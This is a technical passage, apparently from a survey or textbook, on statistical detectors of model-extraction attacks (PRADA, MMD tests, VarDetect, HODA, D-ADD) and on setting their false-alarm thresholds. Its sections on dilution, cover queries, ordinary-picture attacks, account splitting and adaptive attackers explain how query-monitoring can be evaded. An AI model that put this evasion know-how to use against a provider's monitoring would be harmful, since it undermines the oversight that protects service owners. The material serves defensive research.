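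The traffic sign data also included realistic repetition, because a car's camera photographs the same sign repeatedly as the car approaches. Juuti and colleagues simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 photographs, shuffling the order of the sequences but keeping each one together. Distances are small within a sequence and larger between sequences, so D no longer looks normally distributed even though nobody is attacking. The German photographs needed a threshold of 0.87 to avoid false alarms, while Belgian signs and random pixels caused none at higher thresholds.

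### Distances and nearest distances

The theoretical case for PRADA starts from the claim that the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, is almost normal. One work cited for this, Philip's *The Probability Distribution of the Distance Between Two Random Points*, derives the exact distribution for a three-dimensional box. The result is a long piecewise formula, which Philip does not call normal. On a line of length 1, the same approach gives a probability of 1 − (1 − v)² that two random points lie within v of each other. Distances near zero are then the most common, so the distribution looks nothing like a bell curve.

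The claim that distances follow a bell curve is much more accurate for images with many independent pixels. The squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel, and sums of many independent terms are close to normally distributed. For two images of 784 random pixels between 0 and 1, the distance averages about 11.4 with a standard deviation of only 0.24, and its distribution is very nearly a bell curve. This effect is weaker for real photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness and so are not independent.

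But PRADA does not record the distance between two random pictures. It records the distance from each picture to the nearest member of a set, and the smallest of many values follows a different law. *PRIVET* (2025), a study of whether image generators copy their training data, sets out what happens when the data spread in d directions around a point. As the number N of stored points grows, the nearest distance tends towards a Weibull distribution:

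Pr[nearest distance > r] = exp[−(r/s)ᵈ]

The scale s shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). With one direction (d = 1), the distribution is exponential, which is highest at zero and has a long right tail. With two (d = 2), it is a Rayleigh distribution, which has a single lopsided hump. *Distance Distributions in Finite Uniformly Random Networks* (2008) gives the same two results for points scattered at random on a line and on a plane.

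As the number of directions grows, the lopsidedness fades and then returns in reverse, with a longer left tail. In the limit of very many directions, W for a large sample is about 0.94 before PRADA removes outliers. This is above both thresholds in the traffic-sign table but below both for digits. Nearest distances can therefore be close enough to normal for PRADA to work, but the theory of random points does not guarantee that they will be.

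Another difficulty is that the distances shrink as a growing set gets larger. If pictures vary in only two directions, the typical nearest distance becomes ten times smaller as the set grows from 10 members to 1,000. With 20 directions, it falls by about a fifth. D therefore mixes distances from different stages of the account's history, so even a perfectly steady user's distances don't come from one fixed distribution. D also mixes distances from different labels, and handwritten 1s, for example, vary less than handwritten 8s. PRADA reduces the shrinkage by keeping very close pictures out of the growing sets, though their distances still enter D.

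The evidence that benign distances are roughly normal is therefore mostly empirical, and it has to be collected again for each service.

### A threshold without a guaranteed false-alarm rate

The usual Shapiro–Wilk test compares W with a cutoff that depends on the sample size. The cutoff that 5% of truly normal samples fall below is about 0.975 for samples of 100 values and about 0.997 for samples of 1,000. PRADA uses the same threshold δ for any number of distances. If benign distances were independent and exactly normal, a δ of 0.96 would flag about 0.4% of samples of 100 distances and practically none of 1,000.

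Since they are neither, these rates don't apply. In a long stream of unchanging traffic, W settles near a value that depends on the shape of the distances' distribution, and PRADA will keep flagging the user only if that value is below δ. More data cannot correct these false alarms, because the distances really aren't normal and the mistake is to treat this as evidence of an attack.

Juuti and colleagues suggest a training period with only benign queries, after which the provider picks the highest δ that causes no false alarms. The false-alarm rate on the training traffic is then zero by construction, which is little evidence of the rate for new users. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests PRADA on language-model queries and replaces the fixed δ with the 95th percentile of the anomaly scores of 16 benign batches, each with 50 queries. The target false-alarm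 rate is therefore 5%, but only four benign batches remained for checking it, so the measured rate could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The batches are also half the size that Juuti and colleagues considered necessary.

### Attacks that send ordinary pictures

PRADA's assumption about attackers fails when they send unaltered pictures. In the Knockoff Nets attack, the attacker sends ordinary photographs from another collection, so the distances between them need not repeat.

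*HODA* (2021) tested PRADA against this attack and against two that alter pictures. The targets were classifiers for CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred. There were 10,000 simulated attackers for each attack and 10,000 benign users, and PRADA flagged at most 0.05% of the benign users. The table gives the detection rates for the two attacks of each kind:

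| Target | Queries per user | δ | Altered pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.818 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 0.973 | 96.7%, 94.2% | 4.4%, 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 0.550 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 0.953 | 67.3%, 73.5% | 0%, 0% |

PRADA probably needed more queries on CIFAR-100 because of the number of categories. It compares a picture only with others that received the same label, and 500 queries spread over 100 labels leave about five pictures for each. The thresholds also range from 0.550 to 0.973, so a provider could not reuse one service's δ for another.

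PRADA almost entirely missed the attackers who sent ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 queries, its AUROC scores against them were 0.126 and 0.277, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The distances between these attackers' queries were usually closer to a bell curve than those between benign users' queries, so no choice of δ would have helped. *D-ADD* (2025) found the same problem by plotting the distances. When an attacker sent pictures of clothing to a digit classifier, or CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the histogram's shape did not reveal which stream was the attack.

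Some attackers have no pictures and train a second network to generate them. *FlowGuard* (2026) tested PRADA on two such attacks, with one run per condition. PRADA caught 84% and 83% of the attack queries in one setting and none in another.

A test of normality can also flag a mix of attack and ordinary queries more often than attack queries alone. Liu and colleagues adapted PRADA's score to language-model traffic. On five of their datasets, the adapted score's detection rate, averaged over different shares of attack queries, ranged from 16.4% to 65.5%, with false alarm rates between 3.3% and 6.7%. On one of the five, it flagged 76.7% of windows in which half the queries were attacks, but only 21.3% of windows in which all of them were. This is likely because the distances have two peaks when the two kinds of query are mixed, but may have only one when either kind appears alone.

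### What it costs to hide

Juuti and colleagues also considered an adaptive attacker who knows the algorithm and δ. Such an attacker could send extra queries, useless for copying the model, to restore the bell shape. They calculated how many would be necessary:

| Classifier | Attack | Original queries | Extra queries | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Papernot | 1,600 | 14,274 | 890% |
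| Digits | T-RND | 1,600 | 4,764 | 300% |
| Digits | Tramèr | 10,000 | 79,980 | 800% |
| Traffic signs | Papernot | 6,680 | 41,160 | 620% |
| Traffic signs | T-RND | 6,680 | 41,178 | 620% |
| Traffic signs | Tramèr | 10,000 | 99,990 | 1,000% |

If the provider charges per query, the attacks become four to eleven times as expensive. Juuti and colleagues call these figures a lower bound because they added suitable distances to D without finding pictures that would produce them. They tried several simple ways of making such pictures, and none fooled PRADA.

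However, the bound holds only for this way of hiding. The CIFAR results indicate that an attacker who sends ordinary photographs from the start may need no extra queries. Juuti and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can evade PRADA by splitting the attack among enough accounts.

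## Comparing a batch of queries with a benign sample

PRADA uses only the distances between an account's own queries, so it misses attackers who send ordinary photographs. A detector can instead compare the queries with a benign reference set using a two-sample test, which measures how surprising the difference between the two sets would be if both came from the same distribution.

Such a test can flag a batch even when each query in it looks ordinary, as in the earlier example of windows with too many school mathematics questions.

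### Maximum mean discrepancy

Counting mathematics questions works only if the provider already knows which topic to count. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole distributions without a list of topics. It needs a kernel, which is a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two queries are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical queries and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are independent draws from a distribution P, and y and y′ from Q, then

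MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over all possible draws. The first two terms are the average similarities within each distribution, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise.

A detector has only samples, x₁ to xₘ and y₁ to yₙ, so it estimates the three averages:

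MMD²ᵤ = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out each query's comparison with itself. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many samples.

Suppose each query is a single number and k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2). For the samples {0, 1} and {3, 4}:

- Within each sample, the only pair is 1 apart, so the average similarity is e^(−0.5) = 0.607.
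- Between the samples, the distances are 3, 4, 2 and 3, and the average similarity is 0.039.
- The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.039 = 1.13.

Comparing {0, 1} with itself gives an average similarity between the samples of (1 + 0.607 + 0.607 + 1)/4 = 0.803 and an estimate of 1.213 − 1.607 = −0.39. When both samples come from the same distribution, the estimate varies around an average of zero, so it must sometimes be negative, even though the true squared distance never is.

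The name "maximum mean discrepancy" (MMD) comes from an equivalent definition, which *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection* (2019) gives. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's mean on one sample and its mean on the other, across all functions in a given family.

### Bandwidth and threshold

The Gaussian kernel is usually written as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two queries and σ is the bandwidth. The example above used σ = 1. With σ = 0.1, even the similarity between 0 and 1 is practically zero, so the estimate for {0, 1} and {3, 4} is practically zero too, although the samples are clearly different. With σ = 100, all the similarities are close to 1 and the estimate is 0.0009. The small estimate is not a problem in itself, because the threshold shrinks too. But a very wide kernel detects little except a difference between the samples'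 averages, so it could miss a window with two opposite kinds of query whose average is normal.

The median heuristic is a popular compromise that sets σ to the median distance between queries. Liu and colleagues apply it to benign embeddings and then average four kernels, with bandwidths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times that median.

The detector also needs an estimate of how large the MMD could be by chance alone. A permutation test pools the two samples, repeatedly divides the pool at random into two new samples, and recalculates the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of divisions, including the original one, with an MMD at least as large as the original. The pool {0, 1, 3, 4} can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, with estimates of 1.13, −0.48 and −0.65. The original division has the largest estimate, but its p-value is still 1/3. Two samples of four have 35 possible divisions,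 so complete separation could give a p-value of about 0.03.

This method assumes that the queries are independent. If an ordinary user rewords each question five times, 100 queries contain only 20 separate questions, and the test will flag such users too often.

### Other distances between samples

Energy distance replaces similarities with plain distances:

√(2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖)

For {0, 1} and {3, 4}, the average distance between samples is 3 and the two points in each sample are 1 apart, so the energy distance is √(6 − 1 − 1) = 2. Energy distance is a form of MMD with a different kernel. It has no bandwidth to choose, but a few very distant queries can affect it more than they would affect a Gaussian MMD.

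The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference, across all values, between the share of one sample below a value and the share of the other below it. For {0, 1} and {3, 4} it is 1, its maximum, because all of the first sample and none of the second lies below 2. In its usual form it works only for single numbers, so a provider could apply it to query lengths or anomaly scores but not directly to embeddings.

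A histogram distance sorts queries into categories and compares each category's share of the batch with its share of the benign sample. It is easy to calculate and to explain to an analyst, but it misses any change within a category.

### How cover traffic weakens the signal

Cover queries and pooled accounts both reduce ρ, the attacker's share of a window, and the signal falls with it. The size of the loss follows from another way of writing the MMD. Every kernel of this kind corresponds to a list of features φ(x), possibly infinitely long, and the MMD is the straight-line distance between the average features of the two distributions. Let μ_b be the average for benign queries and μ_a the average for attack queries. If a share ρ of the window comes from the attacker, the window's average is (1 − ρ)μ_b + ρμ_a, and its difference from the benign average is

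(1 − ρ)μ_b + ρμ_a − μ_b = ρ(μ_a − μ_b)

The distance is therefore multiplied by ρ, and the squared MMD by ρ². If the attacker sends 5% of the queries, the squared MMD is 1/400 of its value for a batch containing only the attacker's queries.

The mathematics example confirms this. Suppose the only kinds of query are "mathematics" and "everything else", and let the kernel be 1 for two queries of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD is then the sum of the squared differences in each kind's share. Benign traffic is 2% mathematics. An attacker whose queries are 80% mathematics differs from it by 78 percentage points in both categories, so the squared MMD is 2 × 0.78² = 1.217. In a window with 5% attack queries, mathematics makes up 5.9% of the queries, so the squared MMD is only 2 × 0.039² = 0.003.

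Larger windows compensate because chance variation in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of queries. Halving the attacker's share leaves a quarter of the signal, so the window has to be four times as large. A detector that needs 1,500 queries to detect a 5% share would need about 150,000 to detect 0.5%. Switching to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would not avoid this growth in window size because, although its gap shrinks only by a factor of ρ, its chance variation falls only with the square root of the window size.

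### First tests on adversarial images

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) used these tests to detect altered images. The detector compares a set of natural images with a second set that is either all natural or all adversarial. On MNIST's handwritten digits, most kinds of adversarial example strongly raised both the MMD and the energy distance, and a statistical test detected them with high confidence even in small sets.

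Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own, stronger attack. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, MMD failed to detect the adversarial images even with 10,000 of them, the whole test set. They argued that MMD was one of the most powerful tests available, so its failure meant that statistical tests would need significant changes to be of any use.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) attributed the earlier failure to how researchers had applied the test. They argued that the Gaussian kernel could not represent the relevant differences, that nobody had chosen the kernel to maximise the detection rate, and that adversarial images may depend on one another. They report that the test detects adversarial images when a neural network computes the kernel and the method of setting the threshold allows for dependence. The earlier failure therefore did not prove the two distributions indistinguishable.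 Work on such tests continues, for example in *USAD* (2026).

Checking for near-duplicate queries usually detects a search for an adversarial example sooner than comparing a batch with a benign sample would, so batch comparison is more useful against model extraction.

### Comparing accounts with the training data

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presented VarDetect, which compares an account's latest 100 images with the classifier's training data. An autoencoder first reduces each image to 32 numbers. Pal and colleagues trained it to place the training images around one point and noisy versions of them around another, so VarDetect needs no real attack queries. VarDetect then calculates the MMD between the account's images and the training images, averaged over 100 random subsamples of 20 images from each, and raises an alarm if the average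 exceeds a threshold δ.

The tests of VarDetect used pictures of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. The simulated attackers sent random images, altered versions of real ones, or unrelated photographs. One benign user sent images of familiar categories, and another sent similar images from categories missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. With δ = 0.5, VarDetect detected every attacker and passed both benign users on all three datasets. With δ = 0.25, it also flagged the benign user with unfamiliar categories on two datasets, and with δ = 1, it missed the attacker who sent unrelated photographs on two. The method includes no rule for finding a good δ without access to the attacks.

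Detection did not always prevent copying. When VarDetect blocked attackers on the clothing dataset, those who used unrelated photographs got a copy with 12% accuracy instead of 81%. But those who altered real pictures still reached 75.5%, compared with 84.7% without a defence.

Pal and colleagues also diluted the attacks with benign images. On the clothing dataset with δ = 0.25, VarDetect detected attacks that made up 15% of the stream but not 5%. This roughly matches the formula above. VarDetect uses the unsquared MMD, and the undiluted attacks scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so the score should be between 0.23 and 0.38 at a 15% share and no more than 0.13 at 5%. On traffic signs, the attack that used unrelated photographs scored only between 0.5 and 1 undiluted, and VarDetect did not detect it until its share reached 25%.

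*HODA* replaces the embedding with a measure of how hard each picture is for the classifier. The provider saves copies of the classifier at several stages of training and runs each query through all of them. If the copies label a picture "cat, dog, dog, dog, dog", the label settles at the second copy, so the picture is fairly easy. Pictures that resemble the training data tend to be easy, but attack pictures rarely are.

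HODA builds a histogram of each account's scores and compares it with the benign histogram using the Pearson distance, which is 1 minus their correlation. Suppose benign pictures fall into five levels of hardness with shares of 70%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4%. An account with shares of 66%, 14%, 8%, 7% and 5% has a distance of 0.0005. An attacker with shares of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% has a distance of 1.78, close to the maximum of 2. The threshold is the largest distance found in 40,000 random batches of benign pictures.

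The same paper tested VarDetect with its threshold set this way. HODA used 11 saved copies. The table gives the detection rates for two attacks of each kind. Neither detector flagged more than 0.15% of benign users.

| Target | Detector | Queries | Altered pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VarDetect | 100 | 100%, 100% | 0.7%, 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | VarDetect | 500 | 100%, 100% | 73.8%, 100% |
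| CIFAR-10 | HODA | 100 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | VarDetect | 100 | 100%, 100% | 1.8%, 7.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | VarDetect | 500 | 100%, 100% | 93.1%, 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | HODA | 100 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

Both detectors can catch attackers who query with ordinary pictures, whom PRADA almost entirely missed, although VarDetect needs several hundred queries to do so. Given enough queries, HODA also caught most attackers who filled 90% of their stream with normal pictures. The exception was an attacker copying the CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary pictures. But the simulated benign users sent random images from the classifier's own test set, which is about as close to the training data as real traffic could be.

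*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures how far a query's features lie from those of typical training images in each category. A classifier trained on these distances can raise an alarm after 50 queries. The paper also uses the distances to identify accounts that work together.

### Users with only a few kinds of picture

A customer who photographs only three kinds of animal will look unusual beside training data that cover ten. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, designed the D-ADD defence with such users in mind. It keeps a window of each account's latest queries, usually 64, and groups them by the label the classifier gives them. For each label, it compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the account's features with those of the training images, using the squared Fréchet distance:

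d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)]

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the training images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the account's images have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the result is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25.

The anomaly score sums the labels' distances, each weighted by the label's share of the window, so labels that the account never uses add nothing. If three quarters of an account's pictures have a label with a distance of 1 and the rest have a label with a distance of 5, the score is 0.75 + 1.25 = 2.

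Mei and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and simulated benign users with pictures from three categories of a different collection. With windows of 16 queries and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector missed 1.8% of attacks that used CIFAR-100 pictures. A version that ignored labels did much worse when users sent pictures from only a few categories. The hardest test used a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, where the detector missed 11.1% of attacks even with windows of 256 queries and benign pictures from the classifier's own test set. A window of that size holds fewer than three pictures per category on average, so the means and covariances estimated from it are very rough.

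Mei and colleagues argue that small windows are harder to evade by mixing in benign-looking pictures. Suppose a window passes if at least 10% of its pictures look benign, and the attacker follows each benign-looking picture with nine others. Every window of ten then passes. With windows of five, only those that contain a benign-looking picture pass, so the attacker gets five queries through per benign-looking picture instead of ten. A smaller window helps only when it is shorter than the attacker's cycle, which is ten pictures in this example. A window of 64 therefore helps only if a benign-looking share below about 1.6% is enough to pass.

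D-ADD gives random labels to queries from windows it flags, so an attacker who mixes real images with others can end up with a worse copy than one who uses the real images alone. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker mixed 500 real images with a much larger number of other photographs. The resulting copy was 87.1% accurate without a defence and 10.6% with D-ADD. Training on the 500 real images alone gave 35.8%.

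### Fourteen tests on language-model traffic

Liu and colleagues applied MMD to text. They used four extraction methods, of which one draws on medical questions, one on reading-comprehension prompts in a template, and two on Wikipedia text. They paired these with benign queries, such as real medical questions to a chatbot, film reviews and news articles, to make 14 pairs. For each pair, 80% of the benign queries formed the reference set and the rest supplied benign test traffic.

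The detector processes a window T of 1,500 queries as follows:

1. A small sentence encoder embeds each query.
2. The detector draws 20 batches of 1,500 queries, R₁ to R₂₀, from the reference set.
3. It averages the 20 discrepancies to get the anomaly score:

s(T) = (1/20) Σ MMD²ᵤ(Rᵢ, T)

4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between pairs of benign batches.

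A provider can calculate this threshold once and use it for every window of the same size, whereas a permutation test requires reshuffling the queries for each window.

Liu and colleagues adapted six other scores to the same windows. They include Mahalanobis distance, SEAT's count of similar pairs and PRADA's nearest distances. DATE uses a network trained to recognise replaced words, pseudo-energy uses distances to the centres of benign clusters, and CAP measures how widely the queries cover the embedding space. The table gives averages over the 14 pairs and three random seeds:

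| Score | False alarms | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | 50% attack | 100% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Pseudo-energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
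| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

MMD did best at every attacker share of the queries except 5%, where Mahalanobis distance detected more attacks but also flagged one in seven benign windows. The comparison would be cleaner if Liu and colleagues had set all the scores to the same false-alarm rate.

Detection rates also varied widely between the pairs behind the 59.0% average. At a 5% share, MMD detected every window of templated reading-comprehension prompts but only 4% of the windows in which the attacker sent Wikipedia text to a service that answers reading-comprehension questions. The benign questions in that case came with passages of similar text, so P_a was close to P_b and the discrepancy was small even before benign queries diluted it.

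The low false-alarm rate is also based on fewer independent samples than its 2,100 benign windows suggest. For each pair and seed, all 50 windows came from the same held-out fifth of the benign queries, so if that fifth differs from the reference set, all 50 may differ in the same way. This evidently happened with the Mahalanobis score on the medical pair. Its false-alarm rate was 33.3% with a standard deviation of 47.1 points across three seeds, which is possible only if it flagged every benign window with one seed and none with the other two. MMD had no such failures in these tests, but it raises more false alarms on real weekly traffic, as the next section describes.

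### Why a 5% threshold gave 0.3% false alarms

The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the benign calibration scores, so about 5% of benign windows would be expected to trigger an alarm. Only 0.3% did. Liu and colleagues call the threshold conservative but do not explain the gap. It probably arises because each calibration score compares one benign batch with one other, whereas a live window's score is an average over 20 reference batches. Averaging removes most of the random variation from the reference batches, so the live scores of benign windows vary less and seldom reach the threshold.

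A rough calculation supports this inference. For two independent benign batches of equal size, about a quarter of the variance of MMD²ᵤ comes from the window alone. The other three quarters depend on the reference batch, and averaging over 20 independent batches divides that part by 20. The remaining variance is 0.25 + 0.75/20 = 0.29 of the original, so the standard deviation falls to 54%. If the scores followed a bell curve, the threshold would be 3.1 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.64, and about 0.1% of benign windows would exceed it. Real MMD scores have a longer upper tail, so a slightly higher rate is to be expected.

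Liu and colleagues also varied the number of reference batches. With one batch, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%, almost exactly the rate expected from the percentile. The rate was 0.3% with five batches, 1.1% with ten and 0.3% with 20.

If this explanation is right, the provider could average the calibration scores in the same way to get a threshold that produces the intended 5% false-alarm rate. The detector would then also catch more of the diluted attacks. On five of the pairs, lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection from 74.4% to 83.6% when adversarial queries made up 5% of the total, while false alarms rose from zero to 1.6%.

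### Contaminated references and other encoders

The earlier example of a contaminated reference set, in which clean windows looked anomalous, follows from the dilution formula. If attack queries make up a share c of the reference set and ρ of the window, the difference between their average features is (ρ − c)(μ_a − μ_b). The squared MMD is therefore proportional to (ρ − c)², and only the gap between the two shares matters. Liu and colleagues measured how often the detector flagged each kind of window, using one random seed:

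| Attack queries in reference set | Clean window | 5% attack | 10% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The results fit the formula closely. When the shares of attack queries in the window and the reference set differed by five percentage points, the detector flagged between 57% and 63% of windows, regardless of which had the larger share. It flagged at least 90% when the shares differed by ten points and almost none when they matched. Even 1% contamination of the reference set nearly halved detection of windows with a 5% attack share, because it reduced the gap from five points to four and the signal by 36%.

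The choice of encoder mattered less. Across five sentence encoders, the false alarm rate stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%. The detection rate ranged from 91% to 100% when adversarial queries made up 10% of the batch, and from 52% to 72% when they made up 5%.

Liu and colleagues tested two adaptive attackers on a single task, copying a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One attacker chose queries with a penalty for raising the MMD, and the other chose queries closer to benign ones. When adversarial queries made up 5% of a window, the detection rate fell from 84% to 70% for the first attacker and 78% for the second. At 10% or more, the detector still caught every window. The copies' accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%. Guessing gives about 50%, so these attackers lost roughly a third of their gain over guessing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attackers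 could choose from a larger pool of queries or paraphrase them, and so match benign traffic more closely while losing less accuracy.

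## Setting the alarm threshold and controlling false alarms

Anomaly scores have no common scale, so an MMD of 0.003 could be alarming for one provider and routine for another. Before acting on a score, a provider needs to know how often benign traffic scores that high.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value ranks the new score among the scores of benign queries or windows that the provider has set aside for calibration. With n benign scores and a new score s,

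p = (1 + number of benign scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when p is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate α. Suppose a provider has scored 99 benign windows, and three of them score at least as high as a new window. Then p = 4/100 = 0.04, so the detector raises an alarm if α is 5% but not if it is 1%.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new window itself, so p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A provider therefore needs at least 999 benign scores before p can reach 0.001. With 500, even the most anomalous window gets p = 1/501, or about 0.002, so a detector with a threshold of 0.001 would never raise an alarm.

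Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, treat the method as a wrapper that fits around any score, including one from a neural network that nobody can interpret. The calibration data must play no part in training that network. (Their scores run the other way, with low values for outliers, so they count the benign scores at or below the new one.)

The method assumes only that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. If a benign window is exchangeable with the n calibration windows, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. With 999 calibration scores, the chance that it lands in the top ten is 10/1,000, or 1%, whatever the shape of the score distribution, so the method does not need the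 normal distribution that PRADA assumes.

Exchangeability can fail for reasons unrelated to the traffic. It failed in the MMD detector of Liu and colleagues, which averaged its live scores over 20 comparisons but not its calibration scores. A provider should compute both kinds of score the same way.

### Unlucky calibration sets

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a provider might have drawn, but the provider has only one. If its benign windows happen to score low, every later p-value is too small. Bates and colleagues show that the actual false-alarm rate for a given set follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

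For n = 999 and α = 0.001, ℓ is 1, and the chance that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds r is (1 − r)⁹⁹⁹. For r = 0.002 this is about 14%, so roughly one provider in seven would get more than twice as many false alarms as intended. The relative error is typically about 1/√(nα). To reduce it to 10% at α = 0.001, the provider needs around 100,000 benign scores, about a hundred times the minimum.

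Bates and colleagues also show how to enlarge the p-values so that the false-alarm rate the provider gets with its own calibration set stays within the limit, at a chosen level of confidence. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046. These larger p-values make the detector miss some attacks it would otherwise have caught.

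### When attacks are rare

Even when a detector's false-alarm rate is correct, most of its alarms can be false if attacks are rare. Liu and colleagues report that MMD has an average false-alarm rate of 0.3% and an average detection rate of 90.5%. If a provider used a detector with those rates to check a million windows, 100 of which contained attacks, it would flag about 90 of the attack windows and about 3,000 of the others, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real.

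In general, if π is the share of windows that contain an attack and β is the detection rate, Bayes' theorem gives

share of alarms that are real = πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α]

The table shows how this share responds to changes in the example:

| Case, per million windows | False alarms | True alarms | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks, 0.3% false alarms, 90.5% detection | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |
| Same, with perfect detection | 3,000 | 100 | 3% |
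| Same as the first, with 0.009% false alarms | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Same as the first, with 10,000 attacks | 2,970 | 9,050 | 75% |

Perfect detection barely helps, because the false alarms come from the 999,900 benign windows. Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions in 1999 and published a longer version in 2000 as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example was a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only 66% of alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that people would no longer care about the alarms by then.

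It is less clear how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this question in intrusion detection, so he relied on research in places such as power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most operators would lose all faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. At ten minutes per alarm, the analysts in the first row of the table would spend more than 500 hours finding 90 attacks.

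Axelsson's argument depends on attacks being rare, and a provider doesn't know how rare they are. If one window in a hundred contained an attack, as in the last row, the same detector would be quite useful. But if attacks are as rare as in the first row, the provider needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.009% for half the alarms to be real. A conformal p-value can get that low only with more than 11,000 benign windows, which is nearly 17 million queries at 1,500 per window.

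A second check on the flagged windows can remove most false alarms while keeping most real ones. If it kept 90% of the attacks and only 1% of the false alarms, it would reduce about 90 real alarms to 81 and about 3,000 false ones to 30. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. For example, a customer who benchmarks models on school mathematics would probably be flagged by both checks if both were based on topics.

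### Testing many accounts at once

A provider that tests 10,000 benign accounts at a false-alarm rate of 1% should expect about 100 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, the detector flags only accounts with p at or below 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. The correction holds however the accounts are related, but p can't be that low with fewer than 199,999 calibration scores.

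A provider that can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as "the expected proportion of false rejections". Here, this is the expected share of flagged accounts that are benign, where the share counts as zero if the detector flags nobody. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The provider chooses q, the limit on the false discovery rate, and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k accounts with the smallest p-values.

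Suppose there are ten accounts, q is 10%, and the five smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.008, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.2. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth p-value is the largest one within its limit, so the procedure flags the four accounts with the smallest p-values. Bonferroni at 10% would flag only the two with p-values of 0.01 or less.

This method addresses the base-rate problem by limiting the share of alarms that are false. When attacks are rare, few p-values are small, so k stays low and the threshold becomes strict. In the million-window example with q = 50%, 180 alarms would correspond to a threshold of 180 × 0.5/1,000,000 = 0.00009, the same 0.009% as in the table. If there are no attacks, every alarm is false, so q limits the chance of raising any alarm.

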